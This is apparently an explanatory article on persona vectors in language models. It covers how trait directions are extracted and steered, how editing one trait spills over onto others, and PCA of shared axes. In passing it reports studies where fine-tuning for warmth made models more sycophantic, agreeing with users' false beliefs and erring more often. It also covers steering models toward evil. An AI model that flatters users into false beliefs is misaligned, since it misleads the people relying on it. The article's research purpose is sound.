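# Shared axes in language model persona space and correlated shifts between traits

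## Personality traits as directions inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chatbots built on these models answer in a fairly stable character, usually helpful, polite and a little cautious, but that character is easy to change. A user can ask the chatbot to talk like a pirate, a developer can train the model to sound warmer, and a researcher can alter the numbers inside the network while it runs. Changing one trait often changes others too. Researchers describe traits as directions in the space of a model's internal states, and when they compare many of these directions in one model, they find that a few shared axes account for much of the variation. They don't yet know whether these axes also explain why editing one trait changes others.

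### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model used in many of these experiments, has 28 layers. The numbers that the layers compute are the model's activations. The model computes new activations for every text, using weights that were set during training.

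*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the running list of numbers a model keeps for each token. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting list and everything the earlier layers have added. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

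Because this design is additive, a researcher can also add a list of numbers to the stream. Later layers will process it like any other layer's output, and it stays in the stream unless one of them cancels it. The additive design also means that the individual coordinates have no special standing. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. It therefore makes more sense to look for a direction, a particular mixture of all the coordinates, along which polite and impolite answers differ than for a single number that stands for politeness. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) names the hypothesis that high-level concepts correspond to such directions as the basis for editing activations. The hypothesis works well for some traits and poorly for others.

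### The recipe for a trait vector

Most current work extracts these directions with a recipe that Chen and colleagues published in 2025 under the name "persona vectors". Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) sums it up: compare the activations when the model exhibits a trait with the activations when it does not. The work concentrated on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts), with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. The only input is the name of a trait and a short description of it. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, reused the pipeline for the Big Five, the standard five-factor model of human personality, and give the particulars:

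1. A strong language model writes five pairs of opposed system prompts. A system prompt is the standing instruction that a chatbot receives before the conversation starts; one prompt of each pair calls for the trait and the other suppresses it.
2. The same strong model writes forty questions likely to bring the trait out, half for extraction and half for checking the result later, together with a scoring rubric.
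3. The model under study answers the extraction questions under both kinds of prompt.
4. Another language model, acting as judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait.
5. The researcher averages the residual-stream activations over the answers that show the trait, does the same for the answers that do not, and subtracts the second average from the first.

Researchers also use the judge's scores to filter answers, because a model does not always do what its prompt asks. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) uses the judge to discard answers that are incoherent or do not fit the intended behaviour. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) extracted a vector for altruism from fifty moral dilemmas. They kept a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50.

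Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the last step as a formula. For a trait $t$ and a layer $\ell$,

$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x \in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x \in D_t^-} h_\ell(x),$$

where $D_t^+$ and $D_t^-$ are the answers with and without the trait and $h_\ell(x)$ is the mean activation over the tokens of answer $x$. The questions are the same on both sides, so their subject matter largely cancels. What survives is whatever differs systematically between the two piles of answers. That includes the trait, and it also includes anything that tends to come along with it. Evil answers are probably also ruder than ordinary ones and less like a helpful assistant, and subtraction has no way of telling these ingredients apart.

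The results depend partly on the layer where the vector is added. Feng and colleagues added their ten vectors to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at five layers, and the average trait score was 50.5 at layer 5, 71.4 at layer 20 and 56.7 at layer 25. The choice of contrast also matters. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) contrasts each trait with its opposite, while other methods contrast it with the trait's absence, and the two approaches may give different directions. Sun and Zhang found that adding the altruism vector made a model more generous, but subtracting it did not reliably make the model more selfish. They suspect that selfishness lies in a different direction.

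The method can also fail. Zeng and colleagues tried it on 53 traits in two open models and classed each trait as natural (the model already shows it), steerable (weak by default but stronger when the vector is added) or intractable (no usable signal emerged). OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to write any evil answers, which left one of the two sets of answers empty, so the team had to use an evil vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model. A map of a model's trait vectors therefore includes only traits that the model would act out.

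### Projection and cosine similarity

Two measurements recur throughout this literature, and both are easy to see in a residual stream with only two dimensions. Suppose the trait vector for warmth is $v = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the model's current activation is $a = (2, 1)$. The projection of $a$ onto $v$ is their dot product divided by the length of $v$:

$$\frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert} = \frac{2 \times 3 + 1 \times 4}{5} = 2.$$

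This is how far the activation reaches in the warmth direction, and researchers take it as a reading of how much warmth the activation contains. (Sun and Zhang leave out the division, which changes the scale and nothing else.)

Cosine similarity compares two directions and ignores their lengths. It is the dot product divided by both lengths, so it equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Let sycophancy be $(5, 0)$ and formality $(-4, 3)$. Warmth then has a cosine of $15/25 = 0.6$ with sycophancy and of 0 with formality. Now add the warmth vector to the activation, which moves it from $(2, 1)$ to $(5, 5)$:

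| Trait | Vector | Cosine with warmth | Projection before | Projection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | (3, 4) | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Sycophancy | (5, 0) | 0.6 | 2 | 5 |
| Formality | (−4, 3) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The edit did not target sycophancy, but it raised the sycophancy reading by 3, which is the length of the edit times the cosine ($5 \times 0.6$). It did not change the formality reading.

Residual streams have thousands of dimensions, so two directions picked at random are almost perpendicular. With 4,000 dimensions, the cosine between them typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. A cosine of 0.2 between two trait vectors is therefore far larger than chance would produce. This makes some claims in the literature hard to compare. Feng and colleagues call their Big Five vectors approximately orthogonal, but they also report that "nervous" and "careless" point in somewhat similar directions,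 perhaps because texts about anxious people often mention lapses of attention. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* cites work by Bhandari and colleagues that found the Big Five directions geometrically dependent. Part of the disagreement may only be about how small a cosine must be to count as zero.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

There are three common ways to change a trait, and they act on different parts of the system.

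Prompting changes a model's activations by changing its input text, and leaves its weights the same. The user or developer writes an instruction such as "be warm and encouraging", or puts a few example answers before the question.

Steering changes a model's activations directly by replacing the activation $h$ at a chosen layer with $h + \alpha v$. Here $v$ is a trait vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength; a negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the trait. The vector can come from a different version of the model. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) took the direction from a model that had learned bad behaviour and added it at every token position, without updating any parameters.

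Steering works well only within a narrow range of strengths. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. As strength increased, trait scores rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence declined throughout. Averaged over all their trials, steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence, against roughly 88 for prompted ones. A side effect that appears only at high strength may therefore just reflect a general loss of coherence. Steering slightly beat prompting the same model for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9), but did much worse for imitations of public figures (51.4 against 89.1), which require knowledge as well as disposition.

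Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on new material. The developer either trains the model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or rewards answers that score well (reinforcement learning). Because updating every weight takes a lot of computing resources, most of the experiments on open models use low-rank adapters, or LoRA. Take a weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, nearly 17 million numbers. The adapter leaves $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ has 4,096 rows and only $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. With a rank of $r = 32$, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers in $A$ and $B$, 1.6 per cent of the number in $W$. The adapter can change the matrix's output only within a space of $r$ dimensions, which is the same for every input. Unlike a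 steering vector, it adds something different for each token, and its $r$ dimensions need not align with any trait.

How well each method shifts its target trait depends on the trait and on the test. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) compared all three on the Big Five and found that prompting worked best on a personality questionnaire. These differences complicate any comparison of side effects, because a method that barely shifts its target trait is unlikely to shift the others much.

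### Spillover

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, provide a clear case of an edit that went further than intended. They took 1,617 real conversations, rewrote the chatbot's replies in a warmer tone with the same content, and fine-tuned five models on the result. Then they asked the models factual and medical questions. The warm versions were wrong more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average. When the user's message contained a false belief, the gap grew to 11 points, because the warm models were readier to agree. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), which announced the study's publication in *Nature*, gives an example: to a user who thought that Hitler had escaped to Argentina, the original model replied that he had not, while the warm one answered that many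 believe he did. (The preprint's abstract speaks of 10 to 30 percentage points and the press release of 10 to 30 per cent. The 7.43 points come from the regression over all models and tasks and are the safer figure.)

As a control, two of the models were fine-tuned on the same conversations in a cold style. Their accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the errors. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model's score dropped on one of them. A system prompt asking for warmth produced the same kind of errors, though fewer and less consistently.

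Spillover is a change in a trait that an edit did not target. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) define it as the score for trait B after an edit that targets trait A, minus the score for B before the edit. The change in A is the on-target effect, and changes in all other traits are off-target. Because the judge's scale from 0 to 100 compresses differences near its ends, they express each score as a fraction $q$, apply the logit, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and then divide by the spread of scores for that trait before subtracting. On the logit scale, a rise from 90 to 98 counts for about as much as a rise from 50 to 82.

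This definition concerns behaviour as a judge rates it. Spillover can also occur in the activations, as in the two-dimensional example, where the sycophancy reading rose before anyone had looked at an answer. Activations can shift with little change in behaviour. When Feng and colleagues added twice the "careless" vector to a model, its score for carelessness rose from 2.8 to 96.2. With the same coefficient, the "self-interested" vector raised the score for self-interest only from 7.7 to 20.8, and the "dependable" vector left the score for dependability unchanged at 93.5. All three edits moved the activations along the intended direction, by construction. The answers changed accordingly when the model had room to change and had not been strongly trained against the trait.

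A steered model's choices can differ from what a judge's ratings of its behaviour suggest. Sun and Zhang tested this by having their steered model play economic games. In one game, the altruism vector raised the average gift from 15 dollars to as much as 55 out of 100, in line with the judge's ratings. Steering towards forgiveness, however, made the model sound more forgiving but choose less forgivingly in several games. For example, it spoke of rebuilding trust but sent only 30 dollars.

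The arithmetic of the example suggests that spillover in general may occur because warmth, sycophancy and dozens of other traits all have sizeable components along the same few axes. Editing any one trait would then push the model along those axes and change the other traits too. Principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much variation they capture, can find such axes. Two papers describe candidates. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ties a model's default assistant character to a single direction, and *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* reports two dominant axes that match warmth and competence, the dimensions on which people judge one another.

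But spillover could have other causes. Two traits may overlap in a way that no third trait shares. The training examples may convey several traits at once, and Hunter and colleagues concede that theirs never convey just one. Fine-tuning may weaken a model's existing tendencies, whichever trait it targets. The layers after a steered one are also nonlinear, so steering may change behaviour in ways that cosine similarities between trait directions don't predict.

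If spillover occurs mainly along a few axes that many traits share, rather than by these other routes, a few numbers per trait would be enough to forecast the side effects of an edit. Otherwise, developers would have to measure each pair of traits separately, and the 24 traits that Hunter and colleagues chose already make 552 ordered pairs.

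## How a few shared axes are found and what spillover they predict

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a collection of vectors varies most. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for the most remaining variation, and continues until none is left. If a few axes account for most of the variation among a model's trait vectors, researchers can also use them to predict how much an edit to one trait should change any other.

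### PCA on three trait vectors

The three vectors from the two-dimensional example illustrate the steps. Warmth was $(3, 4)$, sycophancy $(5, 0)$ and formality $(-4, 3)$. We normalise each vector by dividing it by its length, which is 5 for all three, to get $(0.6, 0.8)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$. PCA then finds the unit vector $u_1$ that maximises the sum of squared projections, $\sum_i (v_i \cdot u_1)^2$.

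Here $u_1$ is the horizontal axis. The loadings on it are 0.6 for warmth, 1 for sycophancy and −0.8 for formality, and their squares sum to 2. The loadings on the vertical axis are 0.8, 0 and 0.6, and their squares sum to 1. The three unit vectors have a total squared length of 3, so PC1 explains 67 per cent of it and PC2 explains 33 per cent. Warmth and sycophancy lie on one side of PC1 and formality on the other, but which side is positive is arbitrary.

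With $n$ trait vectors stacked as the rows of a matrix $V$, the principal components are the eigenvectors of $V^\top V$, the directions that this matrix stretches without turning. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the sum of the squared loadings on component $k$, and the share of variance that the component explains is

$$p_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

Some researchers skip the normalising step, which can change the axes they find. PCA works with squared lengths, so a vector twice as long as the others counts four times as much. If the formality vector had been twice as long in the example, PC1 would have been within about 8 degrees of it. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* analysed 385 trait vectors at their raw lengths. This can be reasonable, because a long vector may mark a trait on which the model's answers differ a lot, but it allows a few long vectors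 to determine the axes.

"Variance explained" refers only to variation among the vectors in the stack, not to variation in the residual stream as a whole, most of which has nothing to do with character. When *The Assistant Axis* measured activations on 18,777 ordinary chat answers, all the components of its role space together explained only 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variance, depending on the model.

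### What centring removes

Most PCA software first subtracts the average of all the vectors. This step, called centring, removes whatever the vectors have in common. In the three-vector example, it raises the share of PC1 from 67 to 88 per cent and turns the axis by 14 degrees.

Centring also makes the result depend on how the researcher named the traits. Suppose the third trait had been informality, with the vector $(4, -3)$. The model would be the same, and PCA without centring would return the same axes as before. With centring, the average vector would move, PC1 would be nearly vertical, and its share would be 95 per cent. For a scale with two poles, such as warm–cold, the choice of which pole is positive is arbitrary, so the average vector is arbitrary too. Centring makes little difference in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, because the signs there are mixed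 enough for the average vector to have only 6.8 per cent of the typical length.

Other kinds of vector have a real average. A role vector is a mean activation rather than a difference, so it contains everything that goes on in the model while it writes English answers. *The Assistant Axis* therefore subtracted the mean role vector before PCA. The shifts that fine-tuning produces also have a real average. Hunter and colleagues took 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned towards one trait in an earlier round of their project, and measured how each version's average activation on 50 neutral prompts differed from the original model's. All 276 cosines between these shifts were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84, even for traits that had behaved as opposites. A single common direction made up about half the length of each shift. After the team projected it out, the supposedly opposite pairs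 were still no more opposed than random pairs.

Without centring, the main axis from a PCA of those 24 shifts would probably have represented the general effect of fine-tuning. The method for computing trait vectors partly avoids this problem because it cancels anything common to both sets of answers.

Centring helps show how traits differ from one another, but spillover depends on the overlap between the uncentred vectors. This is because steering adds the whole trait vector, including any part it shares with all the others.

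### What the list of traits decides

PCA results depend on the choice of traits as much as on the model. Suppose ten traits, including kindness, have perpendicular vectors that each account for 10 per cent of the variance. If nine near-synonyms of kindness are added, the kindness axis explains 53 per cent, because ten of the 19 vectors now point the same way.

Real trait lists have this problem. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, a fifth of trait pairs belonged to chains of near-synonyms, by the paper's own test. Leaving those pairs out barely weakened the match between the model's trait similarities and those in human ratings, but this check did not cover the shares of variance.

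Different lists also give different leading axes. *The Assistant Axis* used the same pipeline and the same three models for 275 roles and for 240 traits. With roles, PC1 ran from fantastical characters to assistant-like ones. With traits, it ran from calm and methodical to edgy and mercurial in Gemma and Qwen, and from agreeable to antagonistic in Llama. These axes are similar but not identical. With emotion words, the leading axis tracks pleasantness. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applied PCA to 171 emotion vectors from a Gemma model and found 26.7 per cent of the variance on an axis from cheerful and kind to terrified and hysterical, with 13.4 per cent on the next. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found that the first component of its emotion vectors closely tracked pleasantness, with a correlation of 0.89 at one layer,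 but that no single component captured arousal well.

The list also depends on how researchers elicit each trait. When the model in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* received only a trait's name, it produced too few usable answers for the harmful pole of 18 of the 54 morally loaded scales. Adding the name of a fictional character known for the trait solved this. But each trait needed ten characters, five for each pole, and the 385 traits shared 877 characters, so each character was used for about four traits on average. If the same villain is used as an example of both cruelty and dishonesty, the two vectors will overlap partly because of him. A control suggests that this explains some of the structure but not most of it. On the 220 traits for which every prompting method worked, the correlation with human trait similarities was 0.775 with characters and trait names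 and 0.635 with trait names alone.

### Comparison with chance

PCA always returns a first component, even for random vectors, so a share of variance means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is isotropic, which means that every direction in the space is equally likely. For $n$ random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, random matrix theory puts the largest share at roughly

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}\right)^2.$$

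For 385 random vectors in 3,584 dimensions, the first principal component (PC1) would explain 0.46 per cent of the variance. PC1 of the trait vectors in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* explained 37 per cent, about 80 times as much. The participation ratio, $(\sum_k \lambda_k)^2 / \sum_k \lambda_k^2$, measures the effective number of axes. It was 5.16 for the trait vectors and would be about 348 for random ones.

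This comparison rules out very little, because a model's activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along most others. Any vector built from activations will tend to lie along the high-variance directions. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured this effect in *SteerCheck* by computing the cosine between a vector that steers Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy and each of 960 artificial directions. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.014 for directions drawn from the whole space and 0.34 for directions drawn from the eight-dimensional subspace where activations varied most. A vector lying entirely inside that subspace would give about 0.35, so nearly all of the steering vector must lie there.

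If trait vectors in general lie in a subspace like this one, the share of variance expected on PC1 by chance is much higher. Random vectors spread evenly over eight dimensions would put around 15 per cent of their variance on PC1, and more if some dimensions had more variance than others. The observed 37 per cent is still larger than 15 per cent, but by a factor of about 2.5 rather than 80.

A stricter null should therefore match the covariance of the model's own activations, that is, how strongly they vary in each direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) built such a baseline for a related purpose in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They generated pairs of random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, then shifted GPT-2's activations along the difference between each pair. These shifts changed the model's predictions more than isotropic shifts did. In earlier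 work, the errors of a popular tool for decomposing activations had seemed abnormally disruptive compared with isotropic noise, but they seemed ordinary compared with matched noise.

The same idea would work for trait vectors. A researcher could draw two random batches of ordinary chat answers, average the activations in each, subtract one average from the other, repeat this 385 times, and run PCA on the 385 differences. The answers should be ordinary because a pool of cruel, kind, lazy and brilliant answers would already contain the axes in question. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* tests its match with human ratings by permutation but reports no such null for its 37 per cent figure.

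The alternative of shuffling the labels works less well than it should. Luo and colleagues also rebuilt their vector after flipping a coin for each of its 128 pairs of examples to decide which member counted as positive. A quarter of the shuffled versions still had a cosine above 0.5 with the original, although the shuffling should have destroyed the vector's meaning. The differences within the pairs mostly lay along one line, so adding them up with random signs usually gave a vector along that line.

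Small samples are another reason for caution. Hunter and colleagues looked for common factors in edited models' scores on 19 traits. They used Horn's parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile for random tables of the same size. With 73 to 89 edited models per base model, they kept three factors for two base models and four for the third. With only the 14 to 18 fine-tuned models that raised a trait, they kept one or two.

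If PC1 failed a covariance-matched test, it would not be specific to personality, but it could still cause spillover, because two trait vectors that both lie along the direction in which the model's activations vary most would still overlap. The spillover would also extend beyond traits to anything else on that direction, such as the length or formatting of answers.

### Splitting the overlap between two traits

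Let $u_1, \dots, u_K$ be the shared axes, which are perpendicular unit vectors. The unit vector for trait A is the sum of its loadings $a_k$ along those axes and a remainder $r_A$ perpendicular to all of them, and the same goes for trait B:

$$v_A = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k u_k + r_A, \qquad v_B = \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k u_k + r_B.$$

As in the two-dimensional example, steering towards A with strength $\alpha$ changes the reading for B by $\alpha\,(v_A \cdot v_B)$. Because the axes are perpendicular to one another and to the remainders, all the cross terms vanish:

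$$v_A \cdot v_B = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k b_k + r_A \cdot r_B.$$

The sum of products is the spillover through the shared axes. The last term is any other overlap between A and B, which may arise because both involve talking about money.

Suppose traits A and B have loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 on a single shared axis. The axis contributes $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ to their overlap. The remainders have lengths $\sqrt{1 - 0.36} = 0.8$ and $\sqrt{1 - 0.25} \approx 0.87$. If the cosine between the remainders is 0.1, they contribute $0.8 \times 0.87 \times 0.1 \approx 0.07$. The total overlap is about 0.37, and 81 per cent of it comes from the shared axis, even though each trait's remainder is longer than its component along the axis.

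If the researcher subtracts the shared part of A and steers with $r_A$ alone, the reading for B rises by only 0.07 per unit of strength. The reading for A also rises by less, 0.64 instead of 1. Increasing the strength until A's reading rises by 1 again brings the spillover to about 0.11, still well below 0.37.

A percentage such as the 81 per cent makes sense only when the shared part and the remainder have the same sign. With loadings of 0.6 and −0.5, the shared part would be −0.30, the remainders would still add 0.07, and the total would be −0.23.

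The total overlap doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but how much of it counts as shared does. With enough axes, one could count every overlap as shared, so the hypothesis is meaningful only if $K$ is small. Ideally, the researcher would also compute the axes from a list of traits that leaves out A and B. Leaving them out hardly matters with 385 traits, but with only five, A and B would largely determine the axis that is supposed to explain them.

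### From one pair to all pairs

For a whole list of traits, the shares of variance already contain the answer on average. Let the rows of $V$ be $n$ unit vectors, without centring. The matrix $VV^\top$ then holds all their cosines, and its nonzero eigenvalues are the same $\lambda_k$ as before. They add up to $n$, so $\lambda_k = n p_k$. The squared entries of a symmetric matrix add up to the sum of its squared eigenvalues, and dividing by the $n^2$ pairs gives

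$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} \cos^2(v_i, v_j) = \sum_k p_k^2.$$

This holds in the three-vector example, where the pairwise cosines are 0.6, 0 and −0.8. Counting each pair in both orders and each vector with itself, the mean squared cosine is $(3 + 2 \times 0.36 + 2 \times 0.64)/9 = 5/9$. The shares were 2/3 and 1/3, and their squares also add up to 5/9.

Squaring the shares gives large ones more weight. If PC1 has 37 per cent and PC2 has 22 per cent, together they contribute $0.137 + 0.048 = 0.185$. If every later component has less than 10 per cent, the remaining 41 per cent can contribute at most about 0.040, the total for four components of 10 per cent and one of 1 per cent. The first two axes would then account for at least $0.185/0.225$, or about 82 per cent, of the squared overlap.

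These shares come from *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, but the 82 per cent is arithmetic rather than a result of the paper, and the analysis meets only one of the two conditions. It effectively meets the condition that the vectors are not centred, because even if the software centred them, their average was so short that subtracting it removed at most half a per cent of their total squared length. The other condition fails because the vectors kept their raw lengths. The identity therefore holds for squared dot products, which give long vectors more weight, and the figure for true cosines could be higher or lower. The paper's appendix on the PCA also allows a tighter estimate. A participation ratio of 5.16 means that the squared shares add up to $1/5.16 \approx 0.194$, and the two leading components account for about 94 per cent of that.

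Two axes that explain 59 per cent of the variance may therefore account for more than nine tenths of the squared overlap between traits. The other 41 per cent is spread across many components, with 21 needed to reach 90 per cent of the variance, so the parts of two traits that lie outside the shared axes seldom overlap much. The nine-tenths figure is an average, weighted heavily towards strongly related pairs. Near-synonyms will also overlap outside the two axes, and a moderately related pair may depend less on those axes than the average suggests.

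The same arithmetic bears on the claim that trait vectors are nearly independent. In the 385-trait list, the mean cosine was only 0.003 because positive and negative values cancelled, while the root mean square was about 0.44. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports mean cosines of about 0.09 and 0.08 between Big Five steering vectors in two models and calls the traits weakly correlated on average. If these are means of signed values, we can infer little from them about how much any one trait would spill over onto another.

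### From overlap to behaviour

The formula concerns readings inside the model. To get from there to behaviour, one has to assume that the score for B rises in proportion to its reading, at some rate $g_B$ that differs between traits:

$$S(A \to B) \approx \alpha\, g_B\, (v_A \cdot v_B).$$

Consistent with this, Feng and colleagues found that steering with the "nervous" vector alone moved the score for carelessness, a positively correlated trait, by 18 per cent as much as the score for nervousness. If both scores respond equally well to steering, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.18 between the two trait vectors. A single pair of traits can't show whether the overlap comes from an axis that many traits share.

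Luo and colleagues provide a fuller test, for one behaviour at one layer of one model. They steered Qwen3-14B along each of their 960 artificial directions and compared the effect on sycophancy with that of the real vector. The effect rose steadily with the cosine, but not in proportion:

| Cosine with the real vector | Effect, as a percentage of the real vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80 |
| −0.12 | 26 |
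| 0.00 | 29 |
| 0.12 | 54 |
| 0.30 | 73 |
| 0.49 | 85 |
| 0.90 | 97 |

A direction with a cosine of 0.3 had nearly three quarters of the full effect. This may be partly because the team adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so directions that the model responds to weakly were pushed harder. The table also mixes directions that the team built in different ways, which may differ in more than their cosine.

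The isotropic directions were almost perpendicular to the real vector but still had 26.5 per cent of its effect on average. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn, so effects that changed sign with the direction would have averaged out to zero. The remaining effect must come from disturbing the model at all, regardless of direction.

The approximation may also fail when edits combine. *Persona Non Grata* treats steering towards several traits as the sum of the separate edits. This gave useful predictions for single traits in Llama 3.1 8B, but combinations of traits in Qwen3.5-9B did not match that sum.

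Fine-tuning on examples of A shifts the activations by some vector $\delta_A$, which may not point along $v_A$, so the formula uses $\delta_A \cdot v_B$ instead.

### Predictions, and how rival causes would fare

Hunter and colleagues similarly hypothesize that spillover is proportional to the alignment between trait directions, and that pushing a trait down mirrors pushing it up. They gave this geometric assumption to Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it to forecast their results. Claude could read the trait definitions and test questions but had no access to activations, so this tested its guesses about the geometry, not the geometry itself. A direct test would have to separate shared axes from three other causes of spillover.

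Under drift, each trait moves by its own fixed amount, regardless of which trait the edit targets. Drift is a serious candidate explanation, since it predicted fine-tuning spillover with a rank correlation of 0.58 in Hunter and colleagues' experiments.

To limit correlations between traits in the training data, the team scored every example answer for every trait and replaced questions that brought out several traits. But training data also reflects the traits of the model that wrote it. In an earlier experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers that three other models had written without any instruction about traits. Llama's traits shifted towards those of the writer, with a correlation of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B, 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini and an inconclusive 0.38 for Nemotron.

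A halo effect would arise in the judge. If an answer makes a good general impression, the judge may score it higher for honesty, care and cooperation, even if the model has changed in only one respect. A second judge re-scored 1,200 of the answers, and its scores correlated at 0.92 with the first judge's, but both judges are language models and could easily share the same halo effect.

The formula makes five predictions that can help to tell these causes apart.

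1. The table of spillovers should have low rank, which means that a few numbers per trait reproduce nearly all the off-target cells. Drift would pass this test, because it makes every row of the table the same and so produces a table of rank one. Subtracting each column's average removes it, a step that Hunter and colleagues took before their factor analysis, and if drift were the only cause, just noise would remain. A halo effect would also pass, with one number for how likeable each edit makes the model and another for how far likeability colours each trait's score. Correlated training data would fail if every set of examples mixed traits in its own way, but could pass if a single model had written them all.

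2. Spillover should be symmetric, since $v_A \cdot v_B = v_B \cdot v_A$. This holds for behaviour only if the edits are equally strong and the scores equally responsive, and for fine-tuning only if training on a trait moves the model along that trait's own vector. Drift would fail, because the effect of editing A on B would be B's drift, and the reverse effect would be A's. Correlated data would often fail too: examples of spite probably contain punishment, while examples of punishment need not contain spite. A halo effect could pass. A trait already at the end of its scale can look asymmetric for no deeper reason, so Hunter and colleagues leave out comparisons in which such a trait shows almost no change.

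3. Reversing the edit should reverse the spillover. Let $S_+$ be the change in B after pushing A up and $S_-$ the change after pushing it down. Then $(S_+ - S_-)/2$ is the part that follows the direction of the edit, and $(S_+ + S_-)/2$ is the part that ignores it. All of the drift falls into the part that ignores direction. For the target behaviour of the vector that Luo and colleagues tested, the score moved by +4.23 with the vector and −3.90 with its exact negation, which gives 4.07 for the part that follows direction and 0.17 for the part that doesn't. Correlated data and halo effects would mostly pass this test, since examples of the opposite trait tend to bring along the opposite companions and make the opposite impression.

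4. Steering along a shared axis alone should produce the same profile of side effects as an edit to any trait that loads on it, scaled by the loading. If the cause were drift, a random direction of equal strength would produce that profile just as well, which makes random directions the natural control. If the cause were the examples used to train one trait, the axis would miss the side effects peculiar to those examples. A halo effect would pass again, because an axis of general goodness is exactly what would sway the judge. Excluding it takes outcomes that no judge scores, such as the share of factual questions a model gets right or the money it gives away in a game.

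5. Subtracting the shared part from an edit should reduce its spillover onto most other traits, by the amount that the loadings predict. Drift would survive the subtraction unless it happened to lie along the same axes. So would overlaps that come from one particular set of training examples, because those sit in the remainder. A halo effect would shrink along with the real one, so this test also needs outcomes without a judge. And the comparison has to hold the effect on the target trait constant, since a weaker edit has weaker side effects anyway. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) illustrates the risk. Forcing all its trait directions to be perpendicular made the traits less dependent on one another, but steering became much less effective, and the method finally separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

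## The assistant-likeness axis

When a chatbot plays hundreds of characters, its activations vary most along a direction that runs from bards and ghosts to reviewers and analysts. The chatbot's default persona lies at the analysts' end. *The Assistant Axis* reports this pattern in three open models, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. If trait vectors have sizeable components along this direction, it could be one reason that changing one trait shifts others.

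### From 275 roles to a leading component

The team used Claude Sonnet 4 to create 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive, with five system prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. The team chose questions that different characters would answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work.

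Models often take on a role only partly, so a judge model sorted the answers by how fully they did so. In full role-play, the model never mentions being an AI. In partial role-play, it still presents itself as an AI but shows some of the character's traits. The team averaged the middle-layer activations separately for each kind, so one role could yield two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". This gave 448 vectors in Gemma, 463 in Qwen and 377 in Llama.

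After centring, between 4 and 19 components explain 70 per cent of the variance among these vectors, depending on the model. PC1 is very similar in all three models, with the roles' loadings correlating above 0.92 for every pair. In Qwen, it runs from bohemian, wanderer and trickster to evaluator, examiner and reviewer. Later components are less similar across models. PC2 runs from collective beings (swarm, hive) to individuals (teenager, amateur) in Qwen and Llama, with a correlation of 0.89, but from informal to systematic roles in Gemma. On PC3, the correlation between Qwen and Llama drops to 0.56, and Gemma's PC3 has almost nothing in common with theirs.

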